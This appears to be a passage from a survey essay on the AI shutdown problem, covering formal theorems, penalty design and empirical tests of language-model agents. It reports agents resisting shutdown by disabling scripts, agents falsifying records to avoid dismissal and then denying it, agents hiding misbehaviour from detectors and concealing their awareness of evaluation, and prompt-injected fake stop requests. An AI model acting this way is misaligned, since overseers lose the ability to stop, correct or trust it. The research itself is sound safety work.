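An agent with no preference would escape the theorem, but Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one if it can compare every pair of prospects. Suppose an agent looks for facts, in either a short run or a long one, and finds between 0 and 5. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so it has a preference in at least 30. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. Even an agent that cares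 only about facts prefers to carry on if it expects to find 5 facts by doing so and 3 if someone stops it.

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and resources, and the third theorem takes this into account. If an agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, then under similar conditions it will give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. More patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley considers making agents impatient, but expects this to make them less useful.

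A termination penalty undermines that remedy. Impatience shrinks V, which consists of future rewards, but not a penalty that arrives as soon as someone presses the button. At γ = 0.99, the delivery robot's future rewards are worth only 439 points, but with the penalty it would still give up 104 points to prevent a 1% chance of being stopped.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which outcome an agent is likely to prefer if we know its environment but not its rewards. Their main result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the states the agent ends up in.

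Suppose a robot can end up shut down, parked at the depot or parked at a charging station, and that these states have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. If the robot had 99 other places to stay instead of two, each with a different reward, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders.

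For any given state, the best policy under most rearrangements of the rewards does not stay there. A robot may pass through other states and leave, but it can't leave shutdown, so under most rearrangements the best policy avoids shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this result to Pac-Man, where a ghost ends the game by catching the player. If the rules stay the same and the scoring varies, most scoring systems make it best to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the real one.

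"Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each weighted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely in practice, since designers usually try to write a good reward function. They prove their conclusions only for optimal policies in finite environments, though they expect them to carry over to learned policies.

A designer who adds a termination penalty chooses a particular arrangement of rewards. If that arrangement gives the shutdown state the lowest reward at every step, no optimal policy ends there when it can end somewhere else. A single penalty of 10,000 points for entering the shutdown state would strengthen resistance in an agent that discounts future rewards, but not in one that maximises its long-run average reward, because a one-time penalty averages out to zero over an unlimited future.

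### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies a similar count to a trained agent. The paper assumes that the agent has learned some goal, represented by a reward function, that makes its behavior in training optimal. Many goals can fit the same behavior. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach either the coin or the end.

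The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else, and either choice leads only to states it never visited in training. The rewards of those states had no effect on its behavior in training, so a goal with those rewards swapped still fits that behavior.

Suppose the agent's learned goal gives a one-time reward of 10 points for shutting down and 0.5 points for each step at a charging station one step away. With γ = 0.9, staying at the station forever is worth only 5 points, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the station worth 100 points and shutting down worth 0.5, so the agent stays on. Every goal that favors shutdown has a swapped counterpart that favors staying on for each place the agent can keep returning to. With n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor staying on, or at least 90% if there are nine.

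The discount factor has to be high enough for repeated visits to add up to more than one immediate visit. If the station were 20 steps away, 0.9 would be high enough but 0.85 would not.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that every goal compatible with training is equally likely and that no reward is negative. The second assumption excludes a termination penalty, but adding one would only make it easier to prove that the agent avoids shutdown. If shutting down had a negative reward and everything else a reward of at least 0, no optimal policy would shut down when it had another choice. But if the agent lost points at every step it stayed on and none for shutting down, it would shut down, as in the results of Martin and colleagues.

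### What a request tells the agent

In Thornley's model, nobody tells the agent why they want it to stop. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds a step in which a person may first ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the danger should lower its estimate of V. It may then prefer to stop, even if it has no preference in itself about whether to interfere with the button.

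For example, suppose the delivery robot concludes from a dispatcher's request that there is a 5% chance of an accident that would lose 100,000 points. Its future is then worth 0.95 × 4,038 − 5,000, or about −1,160 points, and without a termination penalty it does best to comply. With a penalty of 10,000 for shutdown, V + P is still about 8,840, so it resists. With the penalty, the robot resists shutdown whenever the expected loss from an accident is smaller than the penalty plus the value of its other prospects.

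*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes the argument from information more precise. A robot that is uncertain what a person wants has a positive incentive to let that person switch it off, if the person is reasonably rational. Suppose the robot wants whatever the dispatcher wants, and a planned trip has an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 20. Making the trip at once is worth 4 points on average. If the dispatcher knows whether the trip would gain or lose points and stops it only if it would lose them, waiting for the dispatcher's decision is worth 8 points on average.

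A termination penalty above 20 points reverses this choice, because every stop then loses more than the bad trip would. The dispatcher's mistakes can reverse it too. Even with no penalty, the robot does better by acting at once if the dispatcher misjudges more than a third of trips of either kind.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why such a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn what the person actually prefers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. A robot that is already sure a trip is good gains nothing by consulting someone who might be wrong.

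### Respecting the request itself

Thorstad also argues that an agent may care about a request for its own sake. A dog may want to eat something unpleasant but still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent can prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Such an agent violates Thornley's condition that it be indifferent to interfering with the button, since interfering after a request means disobeying a person.

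Thornley doubts that designers could rely on training an agent to dislike interfering. An agent could keep people from pressing a shutdown button in many ways, such as giving them misleading arguments, making threats, building a decoy button or getting another agent to help. Training against each known method might teach the agent to avoid only those methods. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has a great deal to gain.

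The formula shows how strong the robot's aversion to interfering with its switch would have to be. Suppose the robot treats interfering as a loss of 100 points. At a 1% chance of a stop, it gains 40 points by interfering if there is no termination penalty, so the aversion is enough to prevent it. With a termination penalty of 10,000 points, the gain is 140 and the aversion is too weak. Once the dispatcher reaches for the switch and the stop is almost certain, the gain rises to about 4,000 points without the penalty and 14,000 with it, so the aversion is too weak in both cases.

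Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. That is very different from falling short of perfect obedience. The reply is persuasive for an agent that has learned a broad respect for what people want, but less so for one trained with a penalty on shutdown, because its designer has rewarded it for avoiding what a person would later request.

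### Are all reward functions equally likely?

Thorstad's other main objection is to how the counting arguments weight goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares the agent of Krakovna and Kramar to someone who finds an unattended albino snake. If every goal compatible with past experience were equally likely, a person who had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely to steal this one as to leave it. Real agents learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to honor some shutdown requests could therefore honor an unfamiliar one.

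Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about the work of Turner and colleagues. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Most rearrangements of these values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and the model contains no account of training that could show this.

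In the same paper, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move around within Dreamland, perhaps counting sheep in different ways, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Designers could then make agents safe by giving them access to Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, the number of available states does little to predict what it will choose.

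Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking power from humanity, a possibility that Turner and colleagues raise only in a conjecture about gathering resources.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier paper by Thorstad and partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. The argument treats all outcomes symmetrically to represent our ignorance of an agent's final goals. On this reading, the count describes what to expect from an agent we know nothing else about, not how training works. Unlike the earlier theorems, the argument does not rely on discounted rewards.

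Tarsney also proves that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without information about its goals. The idea that agents tend to seek power therefore often fails to predict what an agent will do, although it predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Much of Thorstad's objection still holds, but not all of it, because developers know something about the agents they train.

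The dispute matters less for an agent with a termination penalty, because its designer knows one part of the reward function exactly. Nobody has to count possible rewards to see that V + P is positive when P is large. What remains uncertain is whether training gives the agent a goal that includes the penalty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as a cost, and cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not necessarily optimize reward. On a small scale, the lunar lander of Pronovost and colleagues did learn to avoid emergency stops, and there the only price of a stop was lost future reward. (Experiments on language models test larger systems.)

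### Staying on as an end in itself

In all these arguments, the agent stays on to get something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how staying on, or almost shutting down, could become rewarding in itself. This happens when the reward function rewards a state for leading to something good later, even though the later good is already rewarded.

The paper's example has three states. An agent earns nothing in a common state until it manages to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal worth M points, and returns to the common state. If M is 20 and each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.19 points per step.

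Now suppose a faulty reward function gives the intermediate state 1 point because the goal comes next. Staying there then earns 1 point per step, while moving on earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and under the true reward function it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. The paper proves that even a slight error of this kind is enough to cause this result if the goal is valuable and hard to revisit, though the proof covers only this example.

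Such errors can arise when a system learns rewards from people's choices, because people often choose a state for what it will lead to. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent with learned rewards stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because being there earned reward and finishing the level would have ended the game.

Shutdown could produce the same pattern, although the paper presents this as a possibility, not an experimental result. Suppose the dispatcher wants the delivery robot to go to its dock and switch itself off. A learned reward might give it 1 point for each step beside the dock, because being there is progress towards shutdown. At γ = 0.999, waiting beside the dock forever is worth 1,000 points, so the robot will not switch itself off for any smaller reward.

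A designer can make a similar mistake by hand. Someone who wants deliveries may penalize every shutdown because a robot that is off delivers nothing. But V already includes the lost deliveries, so the penalty counts them twice. The penalty also applies when nothing is left to deliver. With V at 0 and a penalty of 10,000, preventing a 1% chance of shutdown would still be worth 100 points to the robot.

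## What if the penalty follows detection rather than harm?

An oversight trigger is an event, such as an alarm or a failed check, that leads an overseer to intervene. An agent can avoid setting one off by behaving well or by making it less likely to occur when the agent behaves badly, and a penalty on the trigger rewards both. Deterring an agent that can hide its failures takes a larger penalty than the thresholds for ruin itself suggest, but a very large penalty gives even a well-behaved agent a reason to avoid oversight.

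### Crossing the square

Suppose a city bans delivery robots from a pedestrian square. A robot gains 10 points by cutting across, and a camera catches it half the time. The dispatcher subtracts a penalty P whenever the camera catches the robot. Crossing is then worth 10 − 0.5P on average and staying on the street is worth 0, so any penalty above 20 deters the robot.

Suppose the robot can give up 4 points to cover its identification number, which cuts its chance of being caught to 10%. Crossing with the number covered is worth 6 − 0.1P, so the penalty has to exceed 60 to deter it. If the penalty is between 10 and 60, the robot does best by covering its number and crossing.

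In that range, raising the penalty from 5 to 50 doesn't prevent any crossings, but the share of crossings that the camera reports falls from 50% to 10%. A dispatcher who looked only at the reports would think the higher penalty had eliminated four fifths of the misbehavior.

In general, a penalty deters hidden misbehavior only if it exceeds (g − k)/d, where g is the gain from misbehaving, k is what the agent gives up to hide it, and d is the chance of being caught anyway.

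| Chance of being caught after hiding | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60 |
| 1% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 |
| 0 | No penalty is large enough |

If hiding works perfectly, the robot gains 6 points by crossing, whatever the penalty. The dispatcher can do more by making the robot lose more points for hiding. If it lost 8 points for covering the number, a penalty above 20 would again be enough to deter crossing, and if it lost 10 or more, it would never gain by hiding a crossing.

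### False alarms

Suppose the camera also wrongly reports the robot on 2% of trips when it stays on the street, and covering the number prevents these reports too. A robot that stays on the street loses 0.02P per trip on average to false alarms, so it does better to cover its number once the penalty exceeds 200. It still stays out of the square, but the camera can no longer identify it if it later hurts someone by accident.

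The penalty therefore works only between 60 and 200. Below 60 the robot misbehaves and hides it, and above 200 it hides even though it has done nothing wrong.

The true range is a little narrower, because false alarms also make good behavior less attractive. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that deterrence depends on the difference between an offender's chance of punishment and an innocent person's. Here the difference is 10% − 2% = 8%, so the penalty has to exceed 6/0.08 = 75.

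| Penalty | Cross openly | Cross, number covered | Use the street | Use the street, number covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | −0.1 | −4 |
| 50 | −15 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 100 | −40 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| 300 | −140 | −24 | −6 | −4 |

The range can also disappear, so that no penalty makes the robot both obey the rule and stay visible. If the robot can give up 4 points once to cover its number for two trips, both limits become 100. With a penalty below 100 it crosses the square, and with a penalty above 100 it uses the street with its number covered.

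A second check can help more than a larger penalty. Suppose an inspector spots a covered number on 20% of trips, independently of the camera, and the robot can't evade the inspector. A robot that crosses with its number covered is then caught 28% of the time, and the penalty needed falls from 75 to about 23. The upper limit disappears, because a well-behaved robot that covered its number would raise its chance of a penalty from 2% to 20%.

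### Why the highest fine may not be best

Economists have long studied the same problem in law enforcement. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarizes Gary Becker's 1968 argument. Catching offenders is expensive, so a regulator can save money by inspecting less often and raising the fine to compensate. If offenders are risk-neutral, a fine of 1,000 with a 1% chance of detection deters as well as a fine of 20 with a 50% chance. The regulator should therefore set the fine as high as possible.

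In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) models offenders who can spend resources to lower their chance of being caught. Because of this spending, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. The robot does the same when it spends 4 points on covering its number, which delivers no parcels and protects no pedestrians. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that real firms do something similar by making their activities harder for environmental inspectors to inspect.

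Some later models still favor the highest possible fine under certain conditions. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, finds that harsher enforcement can lead to more crimes but fewer arrests. The highest fine is still best in that model if offenders' efforts at avoidance respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the highest possible fine is best when inspections come without warning, but a lower fine may be best when the regulator announces them. Whether a large penalty backfires therefore depends on what the agent can do to avoid detection, and when.

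### Penalizing interventions

A proof by Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, seems to suggest the opposite. In their method, a backup controller takes over whenever a rule flags the agent's proposed action as too much riskier than what the controller would do. The learning algorithm treats each takeover as the end of the run and penalizes the agent. They prove that with any penalty, however small, every optimal policy avoids triggering interventions.

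The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that whenever the rule blocks an action, it leaves the agent at least one other action in the same state. Suppose a policy sometimes proposes a blocked action. If the agent chooses an allowed action there instead, it keeps running, collects at least as much reward as before and avoids the penalty, so the original policy can't have been optimal.

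If the rule sometimes blocks every action, a small penalty may not be enough to deter the agent. In an example from the paper, the agent can earn 1 point by moving to a state where an intervention is certain, or earn nothing by going elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty has to exceed about 1.1 to deter the agent if the intervention comes one step later, and about 194 if it comes 50 steps later. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, as the thresholds for harm do.

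The researchers saw a related problem in a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. A rule that looked only one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the robot was consistently unsafe once they removed the rule. They think this was probably because the rule sometimes left the robot no allowed action. Robots trained with a rule that looked 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

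A small penalty is enough only for an agent that learns an exactly optimal policy. If the learned policy scores ε below the best possible, the paper's bound on the extra risk of failure is ε divided by the penalty. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 10% for a penalty of 1 and 1% for a penalty of 10. When the researchers increased the penalty for the running robot, it became safer but earned less reward.

The proof also implicitly assumes that the agent can't influence the rule. Wagener and colleagues define the rule as a fixed function of the state and the proposed action. If the delivery robot could cover the sensor the rule depends on, it could avoid every intervention and still cross the square. Their separate safety guarantee would not cover this robot, because the guarantee requires the rule's risk estimate to be roughly accurate or too high. Their algorithm can also update the rule with data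 from the agent's own runs, so the agent's behavior could influence later versions.

### Penalizing the harm and charging for help

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) puts the large penalty on the unsafe action itself. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act on its own or ask for help, and at the same time a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can correct the agent or shut it down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both players receive the same reward, which subtracts a small amount for asking, a small amount for overseeing and a large penalty for any unsafe action. The agent loses reward for an unsafe action whether or not the human is watching, so it gains nothing by hiding the action.

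Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the size of the losses and the penalty. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but gives no end time. If the assistant guesses, it has a 75% chance of causing a security violation that loses 40 points, so the expected loss is 30. Asking and overseeing together lose 6 points, so the assistant should ask. If the designer also penalized every intervention by 30 points, guessing would be better.

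Overman and Bayati give a formula for the penalty that makes the best joint policy safe:

penalty > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η)

Here η is the lowest probability of a violation among the unsafe policies. With costs of 0.1 each and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 20 if every unsafe policy is certain to cause a violation, and 2,000 if some unsafe policy has a 1% chance of causing one.

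The formula can set the threshold too low, because the proof counts the penalty in full even when the violation comes late and the game discounts the penalty. Suppose asking for help at the start is the only way to prevent a certain violation 500 steps later. Asking and overseeing subtract 0.2 points, and discounting reduces the penalty to about 0.7% of its full value. The penalty then has to exceed about 30 to make asking worthwhile, but the formula gives 20.

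In practice, the agents learned to ask selectively. Overman and Bayati first tested a gridworld in which a fixed policy walked through lava added after its training. With a penalty of 50 for entering lava, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening on about 28% of steps. The human player didn't need to know the way to the goal, because each correction was a random move that avoided the lava.

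The researchers then trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on scenarios where an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In scenarios held out from training, the agent asked for help at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Real people might oversee less reliably than the model that played the human. The agent also had no way to conceal a violation, because the simulation applied the penalty automatically. Outside a simulation, someone has to notice a violation to penalize it, so a penalty meant for harm can turn back into a penalty for detected harm.

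### Lower penalties for reporting

An overseer can also give agents a reason to report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell study a scheme in which offenders who report themselves pay a smaller, certain fine and avoid inspection. The fine for reporting is p × s, where p is the chance of detection and s is the full fine. Risk-neutral offenders expect to pay the same amount either way, so the scheme deters as many offenses as before.

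The authority saves money because it no longer has to inspect people who have reported. For example, if 200 of 1,000 robots cross the square and report it, a dispatcher who inspects half of the rest needs 400 inspections instead of 500. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a chance of a much larger fine.

In this model, offenders can't change their chance of detection. If they could, the fine for reporting would have to be lower than the expected loss from hiding to encourage reporting. With a penalty of 100 points and a 50% chance of detection, the formula sets the fine for reporting at 50 points. But the delivery robot expects to lose only 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 14 points if it covers its number, so it would cover its number rather than report.

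A fine of 12 points for reporting would work better. The robot usually gains only 10 points by crossing, so it would normally stay on the street. With an unusually urgent parcel it might still cross, but it would then report itself, because reporting loses 12 points and hiding loses 14. If the penalty were 40, no fine for reporting could both discourage crossing and encourage reporting. Hiding would lose only 8 points, so any fine low enough to encourage reporting would also make crossing worthwhile.

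An agent might also confess to something minor to conceal something serious. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to keep inspecting those who report minor offenses, though less often than those who report nothing. Suppose the maximum fine is 100, and offenders who report themselves are fined 40 for a serious offense and 10 for a minor one. The authority should inspect 40% of those who report nothing, a third of those who report a minor offense and none of those who report a serious one. A serious offender's expected fine is then 40 whether they confess fully, confess only to a minor offense or stay silent.

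Reducing the penalty for those who report themselves can have side effects when the full penalty is large. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) model cartels, groups of firms that illegally agree on prices. A higher fine encourages the firms to spend more on avoiding detection, and instead of deterring the cartel, it can lead the firms to overcharge customers by more. This effect occurs in the model only when a leniency program reduces the fine for firms that confess.

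## What do language-model agents do when told they will be stopped?

In tests, some language-model agents have interfered with a shutdown, usually when it would have left an assigned task unfinished. Clearer instructions removed most of this behavior. In the largest recent study, no model disobeyed more than 12% of the verifiable stop requests in any set of tasks. But in all of these tests, the models learn about the stop through words, and none of the tests applies a termination penalty during training.

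### Math problems and a shutdown script

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model issue commands to a computer and read the results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave thirteen such agents a list of math problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, each agent received a warning that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted an agent as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

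According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% with a clarification that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

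A one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs a training program in AI safety, used the original code on a smaller model, o4-mini. The model interfered with the shutdown script in about 15% of 100 runs, despite being told to allow the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues had found interference in 23% of 1,000 runs.

### An unfinished task or a drive to survive?

The agent could have been protecting itself or trying to finish the problems. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to separate these explanations with a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini could submit its answers only after receiving the last problem, so a shutdown would make it fail the task.

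| What the agent was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown overrides the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. The 7% is low partly because the researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. In many of the other runs, the model tried to submit answers early, save results or read the script. In some of the runs where Gemini was told to allow the shutdown and did not comply, it tried to disable or rename the script.

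The last row is the most informative about self-preservation. In the earlier formula, an agent gains q(V + P) by preventing a stop with probability q, where V is the value of carrying on and P is the penalty for being stopped. Once the task is finished, V is roughly 0, so an agent that still resisted would have to be averse to the stop itself. Gemini never resisted at that point, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs each. This is consistent with an agent that resists to finish its task. It doesn't show that P is exactly 0, because the shutdown was also a direct instruction, and a habit of following instructions could have outweighed a weak aversion to being stopped. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

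The Palisade team has a similar explanation, according to ScienceAlert: they attribute the resistance to a drive to complete assigned tasks, which they find no less worrying than a drive to survive. In the comments on the DeepMind article, a critic argued that an agent that avoids shutdown because it helps with a task is already reasoning as the formal shutdown arguments predict. An explicit instruction overrides that reasoning in one case without removing it. One of the researchers replied that a goal given in a prompt is much safer than one the model carries from task to task, because the same prompt can limit it. That difference is real, but it helps only if the prompt's writer anticipates shutdown.

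Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about the original result. The experiment used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and Grok 4 was the only model that often resisted after an instruction to comply. The DeepMind researchers did not try their wording on Grok 4, so their success says little about the hardest case. BlueDot did confirm that similar wording eliminated resistance in o4-mini, with no interference in 100 runs. (A run of 100 without a failure is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

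### A finance agent facing dismissal

An agent that expects to be dismissed for poor results can also resist by making the results look better. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a fictional company's accounts for five years. They told each model in the prompt that the board would replace it after consecutive losses, and that the board compared reports with the underlying records but nobody monitored changes to the records themselves.

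The company made a profit in the first two years, and all 40 reports for those years were accurate. It then lost money for three years, and the models falsified 7 of 20 reports in the first, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. They often changed the records to match, and three of the four models denied it when asked.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threat. The models had nothing to hide when the company was profitable, so their honest reports from those years don't show how they would have reported losses without a threat of dismissal. Some might have falsified a report just to please the board. Several models did write that they acted to keep their position, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But each model was run only five times, and the prompt contained a strong hint about how to avoid detection.

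In another test, the researchers warned the models that unfair work would also lead to dismissal. GLM-4.5 stopped falsifying reports, but Qwen3-235B still falsified them in 20% of runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100%. An agent that believes nobody will notice has little reason to fear the penalty. It may also have little to lose, like the gambler who needed 100 units, because honestly reporting another loss could lead to dismissal anyway.

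### A thousand dilemmas

Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,000 cases by combining 20 fields of work, 10 roles and 5 kinds of crisis. In each case, a model chooses between a lawful option that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running. They prompt the model for two answers, one to show users, with "superficial" thoughts, and one with "inner" thoughts that nobody will see.

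| Model | Harmful choice, hidden answer | Harmful choice, shown answer | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 92.7% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 68.2% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.4% | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 1.3% | 25.3% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Lu and colleagues take the high rates in the hidden answers as evidence that many models conceal a tendency to preserve themselves. But a model asked for its secret thoughts may instead invent a character with something to hide. The results for Qwen3-30B Thinking are also hard to explain as concealment, because it chose the harmful option far more often in the answer meant for users than in the hidden one.

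A later experiment in the same paper supports the second explanation. When asked for just one choice, Llama 3.1 8B chose the harmful option in 4.1% of cases, compared with 45.9% in its hidden answers. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 8.2%, compared with 25.8% in its hidden answers. Much of what the benchmark measures therefore seems to come from how the questions are asked.

The researchers randomized the order of the options and ran each model three times. The people who checked the cases judged 84.4% of them valid as first written, and the researchers revised the rest. Rates stayed high when the researchers removed the description of the harmful action, or removed the options altogether. But every case contains a threat to the model, so we can't tell from the rates alone how much the threat raises them.

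The wording of the stakes also affected how often models made harmful choices. With one choice per case, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when the prompt stressed the model's mission and described shutdown as the end of its usefulness. Stressing its value to society raised the rate to only 14.6%. These additions also raised the rate in two other small models, but by much less. In the formula, the additions made V look larger.

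### Stop requests during ordinary work

Newer models have faced less dramatic tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a record of an agent at work, cuts it off at some point and inserts a request to stop. The model being tested can then stop, postpone the stop, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. Continuing the task counts as disobeying.

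Seven models were tested on bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and real developers' conversations from SWE-chat. There were 63,000 tests, covering 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption. The models disobeyed 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

In an earlier version, the request arrived as plain text that the models could not check. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The right response to these was to carry on.

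| Model | Disobeyed, could verify | Disobeyed, could not verify | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

All three columns come from Terminal-Bench tasks. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests when it couldn't verify them, but it also ignored all but one of the fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every request, including 26 fakes. A low rate of disobedience can therefore mean that anyone who can slip text into a file can stop the agent. The signature check probably explains part of the improvement in the first column, but the version with the check also gave the models explicit instructions for stopping.

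Some models disobeyed even after checking the signature. On SWE-chat, this accounted for 61% of the failures, or a little under 1% of all responses. In nearly a fifth of the failures there, however, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

When models explained why they carried on, they often doubted the request or put the task first. In the version without a signature check, they most often disobeyed a warning that they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop at once. They ignored it 21% of the time on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 1% and 3% for a message that a human overseer had ordered a halt. Some models apparently took an operator's order to stop as a notice that their budget was running out. In one of the later tests, Kimi K3 answered the budget warning with, "I need to quickly apply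 the fix before running out of budget".

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score on these tests if it persuaded its operator never to ask for a stop. The tests also used only goals supplied in the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would behave if training had given it a goal of its own.

### Models that recognize tests

Suspecting a test may make a model either more or less likely to resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle to solve, which would make resistance more likely. The possibility that the message was part of a puzzle came up in its written reasoning in 89% of the runs where it had been told to allow the shutdown and didn't comply. A model that suspects a safety test might instead comply more readily than it would in ordinary use.

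Recent models often recognize tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's awareness of evaluation significant and says the model does not always put it into words.

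Anthropic also examined the internal activity of the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the same essay, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a measured rate of shutdown resistance for evaluation awareness.

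Biyani and colleagues addressed the problem by reusing real conversations. They asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.79 for SWE-chat and 0.81 for transcripts of real use. SWE-chat is therefore the more convincing of the two settings, although the judges' estimates may differ from what the tested models detected.

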